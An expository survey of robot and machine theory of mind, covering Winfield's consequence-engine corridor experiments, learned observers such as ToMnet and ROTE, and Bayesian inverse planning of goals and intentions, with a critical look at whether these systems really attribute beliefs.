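Only one robot in the corridor experiment had a simulation engine. Blum and colleagues expected problems if two robots ran this version, because each would, roughly speaking, simulate the other as continuing straight ahead. Both would dodge, return to their course and dodge again, until they came too close or failed to get past. They thought small random differences between the robots would probably break the deadlock.

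The pedestrian experiment tested this with two robots approaching each other from opposite ends of a corridor. According to Robohub's *The pedestrian experiment* (2018), Mathias Schmerling adapted Blum's program for the experiment, and Chen Yang later updated it. The robots usually passed without trouble, but in 10 to 20 percent of trials they did the corridor shuffle, which Winfield calls a dance. In one example each robot turned five times before they got past each other, and Winfield was still trying to find out what ended the deadlock.

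The frequency of the dance is uncertain. Winfield's overview reports one dance in five runs, which is statistically compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 70%. Winfield and Blackmore (2021), in *Experiments in Artificial Culture*, give the same one-in-five rate for real robots, whereas the results in the Robohub article came from simulation.

The cause is easier to establish. Suppose both robots are on the centre line. Each one's simulation shows that going straight is dangerous, so each chooses a turn that would be enough if the other kept going straight. They pass with room to spare if they turn towards opposite walls, but if both turn towards the same wall, they face each other again. Usually one robot turns first. The other then runs its next simulation from that new heading, finds no danger and keeps its course.

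Engineers who work on collision avoidance know this behaviour as a "reciprocal dance". As *Velocity Obstacle for Polytopic Collision Avoidance for Distributed Multi-robot Systems* (2023) explains, robots oscillate needlessly when their method of avoidance ignores the fact that the other robot is avoiding them too. One remedy is to make each robot responsible for half of the avoidance. In *NH-TTC* (2019), the rule is

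u_new = ½ (u_old + u*)

where u_old is the robot's present command, for example its velocity, and u* is the command that would avoid the collision without any help. If both robots follow the rule, their half-turns add up to a full one, and their paths become much smoother. If the other robot does not cooperate, the first repeats the rule and halves the remaining difference each time. With a fixed u*, it has made about 94% of the change after four steps.

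Sharing the work does not prevent every dance, and researchers later developed a hybrid method for those that remained. Blum and colleagues expected noise to resolve the deadlock, but *3-D Reciprocal Collision Avoidance on Physical Quadrotor Helicopters with On-Board Sensing* (2014) hypothesizes that uncertain sensor readings can also cause dances.

None of these methods represents what the other robot believes. The half-and-half rule only assumes that the other robot will do its share, so it is a rule about behaviour. Geometry and timing are enough to explain the dance and a way to reduce it.

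### A motion rule or a copy of oneself

Winfield distinguishes two designs for predicting other agents. In the first, the hybrid, the robot simulates itself but predicts the others with a simple motion rule. In the second, the robot sets up its whole consequence engine as if it were the other agent, then runs it. He classes the corridor and pedestrian experiments as hybrids, and uses the second design in his work on imitating another robot's goals and in his proposal for robots that tell each other stories. Winfield notes that even the second design contains some theory, because the simulator needs rules for what happens when objects collide.

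The corridor experiment does not fit neatly under the first design, because its simulator ran the proxy humans' actual control code and so contained a copy of their whole decision process. But that process was very simple, since the proxy humans had no destination and their controllers kept no memory from one moment to the next. A complete model of such a robot contains no goals or beliefs, because the robot has none. The experiment therefore could not show whether the engine can represent a mind, however accurate the engine's predictions were.

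The second design would have to represent more in the pedestrian experiment. Suppose one robot, Blue, runs a copy of its own engine from the position of the other, Green. If the copy keeps Blue's destination, the simulated Green will turn round and drive back the way it came, so Blue has to be given Green's destination or infer it from Green's movements. *Transferring Adaptive Theory of Mind to social robots* (2019) raises a related objection to simulation theory, that sharing someone's desire does not necessarily reveal what they intend to do.

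The simulated Green also needs a map. If Blue uses its own map, the simulated Green will steer around obstacles that the real Green has not detected. Young children make the same mistake about Maxi. To avoid it, Blue would need a second map containing only what Green has had a chance to detect.

Computing time is a further difficulty. Suppose the simulated Green also examines 300 seconds' worth of futures at each of its decisions. It makes 20 decisions in a ten-second future, so 30 futures would require

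30 × 20 × 300 = 180,000 simulated seconds

Even with a simulation running at 600 times real speed, Blue would need five minutes to make a decision due in half a second. This assumes that the simulated Green predicts Blue with a simple motion rule. If the simulated Green ran a copy of Blue's engine instead, that copy would need its own copy of Green's engine, and so on without end.

*Guessing human intentions to avoid dangerous situations in caregiving robots* (Zapata, Pérez and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation that gives the other agent both a destination and a separate map. In the main example, a person is about to cross a room towards a couch, and a ball lies in the way. The robot treats each object in the person's field of view as a possible destination. It plans the person's path with a copy of its own path planner, on a map of only the objects the person can see. It then moves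 the simulated person along this path in the full scene, which includes the ball.

Zapata and colleagues say that in their approach "the robot reads people as robots". If the person hits the ball in the simulation, the robot looks for somewhere to stand so that the person would see it and plan a different route. The robot cannot measure how far up or down the person is looking, so it repeats the simulation for several angles.

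They ran 180 simulated trials and discarded 13 in which the robot detected no intention. In 79.64% of the other 167, the robot correctly judged whether the path was dangerous. All its errors were false alarms, which they attribute mainly to inaccurate object sizes and noisy distance measurements. The simulated person always walked straight to the couch, so the trials tested how well the robot predicted collisions much more than how well it attributed goals.

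Still, unlike Winfield's corridor and pedestrian robots, Zapata and colleagues' robot represents a difference between what it has detected and what the person can see. It predicts the person's path from a map that leaves out an object the robot has on its own map. This falls short of tracking a belief, because the person's map covers only what is in view when the robot plans. It would omit a ball that she noticed a moment earlier but can no longer see.

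### Whether the engine has a theory of mind

The consequence engine meets Winfield's definition of theory of mind but not Penn and Povinelli's stricter one, because it did not attribute inner states to the other robots in the corridor and pedestrian experiments. In the Scientific American article, the roboticist Henny Admoni, who was not involved in the work, says the benefit of Winfield's approach is that the system can explain what it did.

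The researchers also gave the robot much of the information it would have to infer using theory of mind. The motion-capture system supplied every robot's position, and the program already contained the other robots' controllers. Blum and colleagues list both as limitations. They say that robots can learn models of this kind, but that these are usually less detailed and precise than the ones the simulator provided. Cuzzolin, whose principles require such learning, nevertheless cites the consequence engine as an example of using a self-model to predict others.

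The corridor robot predicted the proxy humans well partly because it was given their program in advance. Nobody can give it a pedestrian's program, so the results are limited evidence of how well it would predict people.

The robots in the pedestrian experiment make mistaken predictions but do not attribute false beliefs to each other, so Winfield's claim that the experiment "demonstrates false beliefs" applies only to the robots' own predictions. To attribute a false belief to Green, Blue would need another entry in its model: "Green predicts that I will go straight on." Blue could use this entry to infer that Green is about to turn.

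Blue has no such entry, so it simulates Green continuing in a straight line and turns into the real Green's path. The dance therefore shows that Blue lacks the ability that the false-belief task measures.

The difference would show if the experimenter froze the position data that Green receives about Blue, told Blue about the freeze, and then moved Blue to the left. An observer that attributes beliefs would predict that Green will steer around the place where Blue used to be. Blue's engine keeps a single map for all the robots, so it could make that prediction only if a designer added a way to record that Green's information is out of date.

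Winfield concedes that the model "falls far short of a full artificial theory of mind", that the robots neither have nor represent emotions, and that they arguably know nothing at all. Winfield and Blackmore describe the robots' minds as so simple that the word is "hardly appropriate". Winfield also says that he and his colleagues did not design the experiments to solve the problem of artificial theory of mind, and recognised the connection only afterwards. He had considered the possibility earlier, though, in Robohub's *On internal models consequence engines and popperian creatures* (2014), which includes artificial theory of mind among the things that simulation-based models might make possible.

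In *Towards robots with common sense*, Winfield (2024) still defends calling the method an artificial theory of mind. He argues, in part, that robots can have simple analogues of desires and intentions as well as beliefs. A robot's tendency to recharge when its battery is low resembles a desire, and its target position resembles an intention. He also argues that if simulating oneself and others counts as an analogue of mental representation, then these robots have it. But the analogues he describes are mostly states of the robot itself. The corridor robot has its own target position, and its model of the other robots includes no targets for them.

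Winfield's other argument, made on his blog (2018), is that we treat strangers in a crowded corridor simply as bodies moving at a certain speed in a certain direction. "We don't need to try and intuit their state of mind," he writes. This is plausible, and it is a good reason to build robots that avoid people by predicting motion alone. It also suggests that people often get through a crowd without using theory of mind. Theory of mind helps when someone does something unusual. If a stranger stops and pats her pockets, a pedestrian can guess that she has left her keys behind and may turn round. The corridor robot would update her speed to zero and predict that she will stay where she is.

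## Learning to predict another robot by watching it

A warehouse robot may work alongside robots from another manufacturer without access to their programs. It can still learn to predict their behavior from recordings. Training gives a neural network the beginnings of many recorded runs and adjusts it until its predictions match how the runs ended. Chen, Vondrick and Lipson (2021) trained an observer this way in *Visual behavior modelling for robotic theory of mind* and suggested that its ability to predict behavior may be a precursor to theory of mind.

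### A prediction in the form of a picture

The actor was a small two-wheeled robot that drove around on top of a large flat television. The screen showed green discs, which counted as food, and in some scenes a red cardboard box stood on it as an obstacle. The researchers covered the robot with a black cylinder so that the direction of its wheels would not give away where it was about to go. They programmed it with four behaviours:

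- Straight line: drive directly to the food.
- Elbow: drive to the food by way of one point off the direct line.
- Zig-zag: drive to the food by way of two points, one on each side of the line.
- Obstacle: drive directly to the food if it is visible, and otherwise stay still.

A computer determined whether the actor could "see" the food by drawing a line from the robot's centre to the food's centre and checking whether the line crossed the box. The actor did not use a sensor to find the food.

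The observer was a convolutional network, a type of neural network widely used for images. It learned as follows:

1. An overhead camera filmed each run.
2. A program merged the frames into one picture by keeping the darkest value that each pixel ever had. The black robot therefore left a black streak along its path.
3. The network received a picture of the start of the run, 64 pixels square, and produced a picture of the same size showing the whole path, with any eaten food removed. For the first three behaviours the input already contained the first half of the path. For the fourth it was only the opening frame.
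4. Training reduced the average squared difference between the pixels of the predicted picture and those of the real one.

The network received no labels for which pixels were food, robot or obstacle, or for which behaviour the actor was following. Its predictions succeeded in 99.9% of tests for the straight line, 98.9% for the elbow, 96.7% for the zig-zag and 98.5% for the obstacle behaviour, averaging 98.5%.

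This average is less impressive than it looks. The scoring software counted a prediction as a success if the predicted path came within one robot's width of the centre of the right food. In the first three behaviours the actor always ended at the green disc, so a network that drew any path to it would have scored well on all three. Only the obstacle behaviour required the network to predict whether the actor would move at all.

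In a separate test the network received only the opening frame for every behaviour, so it had no way of telling an elbow from a zig-zag. It responded by drawing either one of the possible paths or a blur. The squared error explains the blur. Suppose a pixel ends up black (0) in half of the possible futures and white (1) in the other half. A guess of p then has an average error of

½p² + ½(1 − p)²

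which is smallest at p = ½, a mid-grey. The blur is an average over what might happen, and a useful warning that the prediction is uncertain.

### Food that the actor cannot see

In what they call a false-belief test, the researchers had the actor always drive straight to the nearest food it could see. Each scene contained two green discs and a box. In some scenes the actor could see both discs, and in others the box hid the nearer one, so the actor drove to the farther one. The overhead camera always showed both discs. Chen, Vondrick and Lipson's *Supporting Material for Visual Behavior Modelling for Robotic Theory of Mind* reports the success rates.

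| Scenes used in training | Tested with nearest food visible | Tested with nearest food hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest food always visible | 97.30% | 56.82% |
| Half visible, half hidden | 98.21% | 100% |

In the first observer's training scenes, the nearest food was always the nearest food the actor could see, so nothing in its training required it to distinguish them. When they were different discs, its accuracy fell by about forty points. The second observer was trained on both kinds of scene. To get both right, its predictions had to depend on where the box stood relative to the actor and the food, as well as which disc was closer. In this sense, the network became sensitive to line of sight without its designers giving it a rule about vision.

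In two example scenes, the researchers also moved the box so that it hid the farther disc instead of the nearer one. The predicted path correctly switched to the nearer disc. Nothing else in the scene had changed, so the network must have been using the box's position.

The 100% score comes from 88 test images. Even if these were independent, a perfect score would be compatible with a true success rate of about 96%. They may not be independent, because the test set included flipped copies of the same scenes. The 56.82% score (50 out of 88) is odd, because an observer that had only learned to predict a path to the nearest food should have failed almost every time that food was hidden. One possible explanation is that no path in its training images ran through a box, so the observer had partly learned not to draw one there.

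The actor travels in straight lines, so a box that hides the food also blocks the way to it. This is a weakness in the design, because an observer could reach 100% by learning that the actor goes to the nearest food with a clear route, without representing anything about sight. Using a sheet of glass instead of a box would show whether the observer had learned about sight or only about routes, because glass blocks the actor's path but not its view.

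Even if the network did learn about sight, the test does not involve a false belief. An actor that cannot see the nearer disc lacks information about it but is not wrong about anything, whereas Maxi wrongly believes his chocolate is still in the cupboard. To test for a false belief in this setup, the experimenters would have to let the actor see the food, hide it from the actor, move it, and then check whether the observer predicts that the actor will go to the old place. This actor would not go there, because its program keeps no record of what it saw earlier.

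The observer could not have handled such a case either. It receives only a single picture of the opening scene, and two scenes can look identical from above even if the actor saw the food move in one and not in the other. The network would make the same prediction for both, though the correct predictions would differ. In Butterfill and Apperly's terms, the experiment concerns what the actor encounters, not what it registers. The mismatch that Chen, Vondrick and Lipson describe is between the actor's real rule and the first observer's understanding of it, so the observer is the one that is mistaken, as in Winfield's corridor.

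The researchers also used a simulated copy of the set-up to test how well the learning carries over to altered scenes. Changing the size of the robot, the food or the box made little difference. But predictions got worse when the colours of the food and the box were shifted 40% towards each other, and broke down at 60%, although the food was still round and the box still square. An observer that had learned that a box blocks the view whatever its colour should have coped with this change. This network had instead learned how green and red patches in these pictures relate to black streaks.

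The article calls the ability "visual behavior modeling", deliberately avoids the question of whether the observer identifies the actor's goal, and concedes that no experiment can prove that an observer models an actor rather than merely appearing to. The evidence supports this cautious wording, but not the supplement's claim that a correct prediction in the hidden-food scenes "demonstrates Robot Theory of Mind".

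### ToMnet and its grid world

Three years earlier, a group at DeepMind and Google Brain had set a test that did involve outdated information. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, built an observer called ToMnet, which watched simulated agents in a grid of 11 by 11 squares with walls and coloured objects. Their aim was an observer that could meet an unfamiliar agent and predict it after a few examples. ToMnet has three networks:

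- The character net turns each of the agent's past episodes into a list of numbers and adds the lists together. The total, e_char, summarises what kind of agent this is.
- The mental state net does the same for what the agent has done so far in the current episode, giving e_mental.
- The prediction net takes both summaries and the present state of the grid, and estimates the agent's next move, which object it will consume and which squares it will visit.

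The networks train together and are scored only on the accuracy of the predictions. In Cuzzolin's notation, the character net carries out most of f, which produces a model of a particular agent, and the prediction net, given that agent's summaries, serves as m. The names "character" and "mental state" describe what the designers hoped each part would do, but the training doesn't require e_mental to contain a belief.

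ToMnet picked up real differences between agents. One group of agents could see nearby squares but had no memory. When Rabinowitz and colleagues limited how much information the character summary could hold, the summaries for this group unexpectedly fell into two clusters. Agents in one cluster followed walls clockwise, and those in the other followed them anticlockwise.

For the false-belief test, they used agents that had a memory but could see only the five-by-five squares around them. An agent had to step on a star before consuming its preferred object, say a blue square. In one episode out of ten, stepping on the star made the objects swap places immediately. If the blue square had been within two squares of the star, the agent saw it move and did not turn back for it. If it had been farther away, the agent didn't see the swap and, like Maxi, set off for the place where it had last seen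 the object.

Although ToMnet's input included the entire grid and every swap, it predicted that agents would change course after a nearby swap and mostly carry on as before after a distant one. The real agents did not immediately react to swaps they could not see, whereas ToMnet predicted some reaction even to distant ones.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained a version of ToMnet on episodes without any swaps, and its predictions showed the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't depend on memorising how agents behave after swaps. This version must have learned something more general from ordinary episodes, in which agents also act on a limited view. It may have learned to track implicitly what each agent has seen, as the researchers propose, or it may have learned that distant objects have little influence on an agent's next step, which would also explain the soft boundary.

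This result is still disputed. Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin rebuilt the system as ToMnet-N and describe it in Alon, Barnby and colleagues' *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025). It also passed a false-belief test, but they attribute its success mainly to pattern recognition, because about a tenth of the training data was false-belief scenarios. That explanation is reasonable for ToMnet-N, but it doesn't refute the original result, which held even when swaps were removed from training. ToMnet-N also lacks the mental state net, which is meant to track the agent through the current episode.

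Other critics object to the setting. In New Scientist's *DeepMind AI is learning to understand the ‘thoughts’ of others* (2018), the roboticist Alan Wagner called the grid too simple to support a claim about theory of mind. *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that the observer has access to the whole grid and only predicts what the agent will do next. A person, by contrast, has to notice that someone's beliefs matter before working out what those beliefs are. Chen, Vondrick and Lipson's observer shares both limitations, although it starts from camera images of a physical robot rather than a ready-made grid.

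Rabinowitz and colleagues also wanted ToMnet to infer where an agent believes each object is, which required labels. They gave the agents an extra output that reported the likely location of every object, and trained ToMnet to predict these reports from the agents' movements. The reports came from the same internal memory that guided the agents' actions, but the reports did not guide those actions. Like Cuzzolin, the researchers accept that such labels are not available outside a simulation, so the method will not scale in this form.

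### Other agents as programs

A trained network is hard to inspect, and it needs many examples. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, represent the actor's behaviour as a short computer program instead. They argue that much everyday behaviour follows scripts, such as waiting for the green light and then crossing, and that an observer can predict it without asking what the person wants or believes. Their system, ROTE, works in three steps:

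1. A language model reads a record of what the actor faced and did, and writes many short Python programs that might have produced it.
2. ROTE scores each program by how well it reproduces the record.
3. It runs the most probable programs on the present situation and combines their predictions, giving more weight to the better ones.

The scoring uses Bayes' rule. For a program λ and a record of observations oᵢ and actions aᵢ,

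p(λ | record) ∝ p(λ) × Πᵢ p(aᵢ | oᵢ, λ)

where p(λ) is the program's probability before the evidence. Real behaviour is noisy, so a program that predicts the right action gets a factor of 1 − ε for that step and not 1. A program that predicts a different action gets ε divided by the number of remaining actions. With six possible actions and ε set, for illustration, at 0.1, these factors are 0.9 and 0.1 ÷ 5 = 0.02. One wrong prediction therefore makes a program 45 times less probable relative to a rival that got that step right.

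Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on ten scripted agents in a grid world, on people, and on agents run by language models in a household simulator. ROTE predicted behavior better than a network that imitates actions, a language model asked directly for predictions, and a system that infers beliefs and goals. After watching an agent patrol one grid, ROTE could also predict it in a different grid without rewriting the program it had inferred, although less accurately.

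In the study with people, ten participants acted out the ten scripts, and another 25 watched recordings and predicted the next moves. ROTE predicted about as well as these observers. But the participants had been told to follow routines, so the result is weak evidence about how well ROTE would predict people pursuing their own goals. The results by task support this reservation, since ROTE did better than the observers on repetitive patterns, such as going up until blocked and then down, and worse on goal-directed tasks, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

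An inferred program is easier to examine than ToMnet's lists of numbers. If the program contains a variable for where the actor last saw a block, and the actor's route depends on that variable, it has something close to Butterfill and Apperly's registration. But ROTE favors programs with such a variable only if it improves the predicted actions. Jha and colleagues say their work predicts only actions. They also suggest that if beliefs are dispositions to act, then inferring a program's internal states and how they change amounts to inferring beliefs. On that view a thermostat's program would also contain beliefs, so the suggestion relies on a very undemanding notion of belief.

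Reading a program as a description of its target also assumes that the observer has found the right one. Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026), in *RevengeBench*, tested this with 75 hidden programs that play five different games. Language models watched each hidden program play, could write opponents designed to provoke revealing moves, and then submitted code meant to copy it. The score was

Δ = 1 − D_min / D₀

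where D₀ is how far a simple starting program's actions were from the target's, and D_min is the smallest distance the model achieved. The twelve models closed between 34% and 72% of the distance. Designing opponents helped mainly the stronger models, because weaker ones tended to write uninformative opponents, such as one that stood still.

Even imperfect copies were useful. Language models given the recovered code wrote strategies that beat the target more often than strategies written without it. But Rahmani and colleagues note that different programs can behave almost identically over any limited number of games. A copy that plays like the target may therefore compute its moves differently, and the variables in its code need not correspond to anything in the target.

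### What a predictive observer represents

The same problem applies to every observer in this line of work. Let h be everything the observer has seen, including what the actor could see and when. Suppose the actor's belief depends only on this history, so that b = g(h), and its action depends on its belief and its goal w, so that a = π(b, w). An observer that models minds would work out b and w and then the action. If the actors it watches always have the same goal, another observer can learn the combined function

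F(h) = π(g(h), w)

directly, without ever computing b as a separate quantity. The two observers make the same prediction for every history, so they have the same accuracy on every test that uses that goal.

The second observer must still represent every circumstance that changes what the actor does, such as a box on the line between robot and food, or an object that moved after the agent left. But it may lack a separate representation of what the actor believes, which it could combine with a different goal. If the actor in the television experiment began to avoid food, an observer with separate entries for what the actor sees and what it wants would need to change only the entry for what it wants. The trained network has no such entry, so it would need new examples.

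High scores can also come from flaws in the test that let a system answer correctly without reasoning about minds. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) audited eight sets of theory-of-mind problems, mostly for language models, and found such shortcuts in half of them. On one set, a simple rule scored 95%.

In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) built an observer network with separate outputs for belief and desire, so the difference between the two can be measured. Each simulated pedestrian walks to one of 24 open places, but some wrongly believe that a few are closed and choose others instead. The network estimates each pedestrian's preferences and which places that pedestrian believes are open, then predicts the destination from these estimates and the path so far. The simulator supplied the pedestrians' actual preferences and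 beliefs for training.

Doering and colleagues also trained a version of their model without the belief output. Its accuracy in predicting pedestrians' destinations stayed within one percentage point of the full model's, even though mistaken beliefs affected where the pedestrians went. Comparing the two models' accuracy would therefore not have shown which one had a belief output.

The researchers therefore edited the full model's estimates to see how its predictions changed. Replacing a pedestrian's estimated preferences with a preference for another kind of place raised the predicted probability of such places by 13 to 34 percentage points. Marking the pedestrian's destination as closed in the belief estimate lowered its predicted probability by only 1.5 points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. The researchers also gave simulated pedestrians the same changes in belief and let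 them choose again. The model's top prediction matched the pedestrian's new destination in 6 to 9% of cases, compared with about 4% for picking one of the 24 places at random.

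## Inferring another agent's goals and intentions

An observer that has stored another robot's goal as well as its usual path can predict that the robot will go around an obstacle. The robot's response to a blocked route can also show whether the observer has attributed the right goal to it.

Suppose a delivery robot takes the north corridor to the lift every morning, and one day builders close that corridor. If the robot's goal is to reach the lift, it will take the south corridor. If its goal is to patrol the north corridor, which happens to end at the lift, it will turn back at the barrier. Both goals produce the same path until the corridor is closed.

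### What an intention adds to a goal

An intention is a goal together with the plan the agent is committed to for reaching it. This usage follows the philosopher Michael Bratman, who in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) rejected the view that an intention is only a combination of desires and beliefs. He wrote that we are "planning creatures". People settle in advance what they will do and arrange other activities around it, so their intentions have to fit into a single plan that could succeed if their beliefs are true. Desires do not have to fit together this way. Bratman could want to play basketball and want to finish his paper on the same day, knowing he could not do both, but it would be irrational for him to intend both.

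Bratman uses a video game to show that someone can aim at an outcome without intending it. An ambidextrous player plays two games at once, steering a missile towards a target in each. He knows the machines are linked so that he can hit either target but not both. Since both are hard to hit, trying for each is a sensible way to improve his chances of a reward. If he intended to hit one target, he would equally intend to hit the other, and so would intend two things he knows cannot both happen. Bratman concludes that he intends neither. The player is still aiming at both targets, so an observer who attributed two goals to him would be right.

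Intentions also resist revision. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) points out that this helps agents with limited resources, which cannot reconsider everything at each moment. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, made the idea precise enough for artificial agents by specifying when an agent may drop a goal. As *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) summarizes it, an agent may do so once it believes that it has achieved the goal or cannot achieve it. On Bratman's account, Winfield's corridor robot has a goal but no intention. It keeps its destination throughout a run, but its engine discards its simulation results about twice a second, so it has no plan to commit to.

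A goal and an intention can predict different behaviour after a disturbance. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, asked 50 people to steer a hungry character across a grid to either of two restaurants in as few steps as possible. The restaurants were equally far from the start, and the players knew that random drifts would sometimes push the character off course. In the last of ten rounds, as soon as a player's move showed which restaurant they had chosen, the game deliberately pushed the character back so that the other restaurant was nearer. Even so, 35 of the 50 players still went to their first choice. A program that maximised expected reward did so in none of 50 runs.

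An observer that attributed only the goal of reaching a restaurant quickly would therefore have been wrong about most of these players. They may have felt committed to their choice, or may not have compared the distances again. According to Bratman, intentions serve partly to save people the effort of making such comparisons again.

Philosophers disagree about whether an intention is an inner state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes a view, inspired by Elizabeth Anscombe, that someone who intends to walk home is already in the process of doing so. The dispute matters less for robots that store their plans, since a stored plan is clearly an inner state that an observer can represent correctly or incorrectly.

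### Rational imitation

One way to infer someone's goal is to ask whether they could have reached it more easily. Infants seem to do something like this. When 14-month-olds saw an adult with free hands switch on a lamp by touching it with her head, many later did the same. If the adult's hands had been occupied, the infants tended to use their own hands. One explanation is that the infants infer that an adult with free hands must have had a reason to use her head. Other psychologists attribute the difference to where the infants were looking or how hard the movement was to copy.

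Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *Rational imitation for robots*, built a similar ability into a pair of NAO humanoid robots. A blue robot walked across a small arena while an overhead system tracked it, and a red robot then imitated it. The red robot's program worked as follows:

1. It planned its own shortest path from the blue robot's starting point to its end point, going round any obstacles that the blue robot had faced.
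2. It calculated the difference in cost ΔE = |E(o) − E(a)|, where E(o) is the length of the path it had observed and E(a) the length of the path it had planned.
3. If ΔE was above a threshold, it added the blue robot's halfway position as a sub-goal, planned again and compared again. If necessary, it went on to add the quarter points, and so on.
4. Once ΔE fell below the threshold, it walked to the end point through whatever sub-goals it had added.

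| Blue robot's path | Was the direct route open? | Sub-goal inferred | Red robot's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Yes | None | Direct |
| Unnecessary detour | Yes | Halfway position | Through the halfway position |
| Forced detour | No | None | Direct |

The red robot treated the blue robot's detour as a sub-goal only when the detour was unnecessary. When obstacles forced the blue robot to go round, the red robot's own plan went round them too, so there was no difference to explain. The red robot started from a different place, so it was not replaying the path it had seen.

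In a control condition, Vanderelst and Winfield put the obstacles back but programmed the blue robot to follow the detour instead of letting its planner choose a route. The red robot again went straight to the end point. Vanderelst and Winfield take this to show that it ignores the blue robot's "(internal) intention". But the red robot could hardly have inferred that intention from the path alone, because the blue robot would have gone round the obstacles in any case.

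A second experiment shows that the added positions are not always the blue robot's goals. Vanderelst and Winfield removed part of the red robot's planning map, so that it took a needless detour. The blue robot walked straight to the end point. The red robot's plan was now too long, but the formula ignores the sign of the difference, so the program still added positions along the blue robot's path until the plan matched. This taught the red robot a better route. But the blue robot had no sub-goals along that straight line; the program added the positions because the red robot's map was faulty.

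Vanderelst and Winfield's own explanation of infant imitation also relies less on goals. They suggest that infants copy an odd action to find out whether it takes less effort than it seems to. As evidence, they note that infants who copy the head touch have usually tried using their hands first, which lets them compare the two. If that is right, an infant could copy the action without attributing any sub-goal to the adult.

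Winfield later wrote that the experiment demonstrates "another key component of theory of mind". The red robot did go further than the corridor robots, because it represented the blue robot's goals separately from the path the blue robot took. But it used the inferred goals only to direct its own walk. It never had to predict the blue robot's next action, which an experiment on goal attribution would require.

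### Inverse planning

Inverse planning applies the same reasoning with probabilities. The observer considers several possible goals and asks how likely the observed behaviour would be under each one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal g given the actions a is

P(g | a) ∝ P(a | g) × P(g)

where P(g) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the observer sees anything. A common choice for the other factor makes cheaper routes exponentially more likely:

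P(a | g) = exp(−βC(a)) / Σ exp(−βC(a′))

C(a) is the cost of the route, and the sum runs over every available route a′ that would achieve g. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the agent picks low-cost routes. The agent chooses at random when β = 0 and almost always takes the lowest-cost route when β is large. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) applies the rule one action at a time, using the estimated cost of finishing the task after each action, and infers beliefs as well as goals.

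Suppose a robot can reach the end of a room by a direct route that costs 4 or by a detour that costs 6 and passes a waypoint. The observer assigns a prior of 0.2 to the goal "visit the waypoint on the way" and 0.8 to "just reach the end", and sets β to 1. The robot takes the detour.

If the robot only wanted to reach the end, either route would do, and the probability of the detour is

e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) ≈ 0.12

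If it wanted to visit the waypoint, only the detour would do, so the probability is 1. The waypoint hypothesis therefore rises to

(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.12) ≈ 0.68

Now suppose something blocked the direct route. The detour then has probability 1 under both hypotheses, so the waypoint hypothesis stays at 0.2. The same movements are evidence of a sub-goal only if the robot could have gone straight.

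Vanderelst and Winfield's program would compute a cost difference of 2 with the direct route open and 0 with it blocked, so with a threshold of 1 it would give results similar to those of inverse planning. But it has no prior. If only one robot in fifty had a reason to visit the waypoint, inverse planning would raise the probability that the waypoint is a sub-goal from 0.02 to only about 0.15, whereas their program would still add the sub-goal.

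### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* that someone who picks up a cup may want to drink from it or hand it to somebody else. More observations do not always show which goal an agent has. Suppose a robot takes a detour through a waypoint when there is a wet patch on the direct route. The goals "visit the waypoint" and "keep off the wet patch" both predict this detour with certainty. If an observer initially thinks the first goal is twice as likely as the second, it will still think so after a hundred detours. To tell the goals apart, it has to see the robot in a different situation, for example after the floor has dried.

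Until then the observer should keep both possibilities open. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) does this for agents that react to one another, such as cars in traffic. Its method assigns a probability to each possible objective, rather than choosing the one that best fits the movements, and accounts for all of them when planning. It also uses visual cues, which could help when an agent has just come into view and hardly moved.

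A language model can show similar caution. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), a model had to choose the goal from a list of block arrangements after seeing one action, putting down block D. It rated them all equally likely because the action did not favour any of them. In another problem, it saw three actions that left C on A and A on S, and it chose the arrangement containing that stack.

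A related difficulty is that a vague goal fits many different behaviours. If a person carries a mug upright to a coaster, her goal could have been "put the mug on the coaster" or "put the mug on the coaster and keep it upright". Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, choose between such explanations by estimating how often the vaguer goal would produce the observed detail by chance. If only 5% of the easy ways of moving the mug would keep it upright, a single demonstration favours the more specific goal by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20.

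### Goals missing from the list

Bayes' rule distributes probability only among the goals the observer has listed. In the worked example, an observer that had not listed "keep off the wet patch" would give the waypoint goal a probability of 0.68 after seeing the detour. If it moved 0.1 of prior probability from "just reach the end" to "keep off the wet patch", the same detour would give the waypoint goal a probability of only 0.52. If the robot's real goal is not on the list, the probabilities still add up to 1, so a wrong goal may look well supported.

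Experiments on inferring goals often supply the possible goals, so the observer doesn't have to generate them. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), 60 people watched an agent act on a set of blocks and judged which of two final arrangements it was aiming for. A household robot would have to generate the possible arrangements itself.

Zandonati and colleagues teach a robot arm a task with one to three demonstrations, which a person gives by steering the arm remotely. A vision-language model uses the demonstrations to write short Python programs, each describing a task the person might have had in mind, such as putting the utensils in a pot in order of size. Unlike ROTE's programs, which reproduce an actor's behaviour, these specify what the actor was trying to achieve and leave the movements to a planner. The planner works out various ways of doing each task,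 including ways the person did not use, and scores the program by how sensible the demonstration would have been if that were the task. The vision-language model then uses the scores to write improved programs.

Zandonati and colleagues tested the system on four household-style tasks. Given one demonstration, it identified three of the tasks correctly, while versions without the rationality scoring identified none. When the robot then had to do the tasks in new scenes with different objects, it planned correctly in 42% of scenes after one demonstration and 57% after three. Removing the scoring cut the 57% to 10%. That drop slightly overstates the scoring's value, because an unscored version did better when the researchers also left the reconstructed scene out of the model's prompt. They report that, with three demonstrations, the full system led such baselines by 28 percentage points overall.

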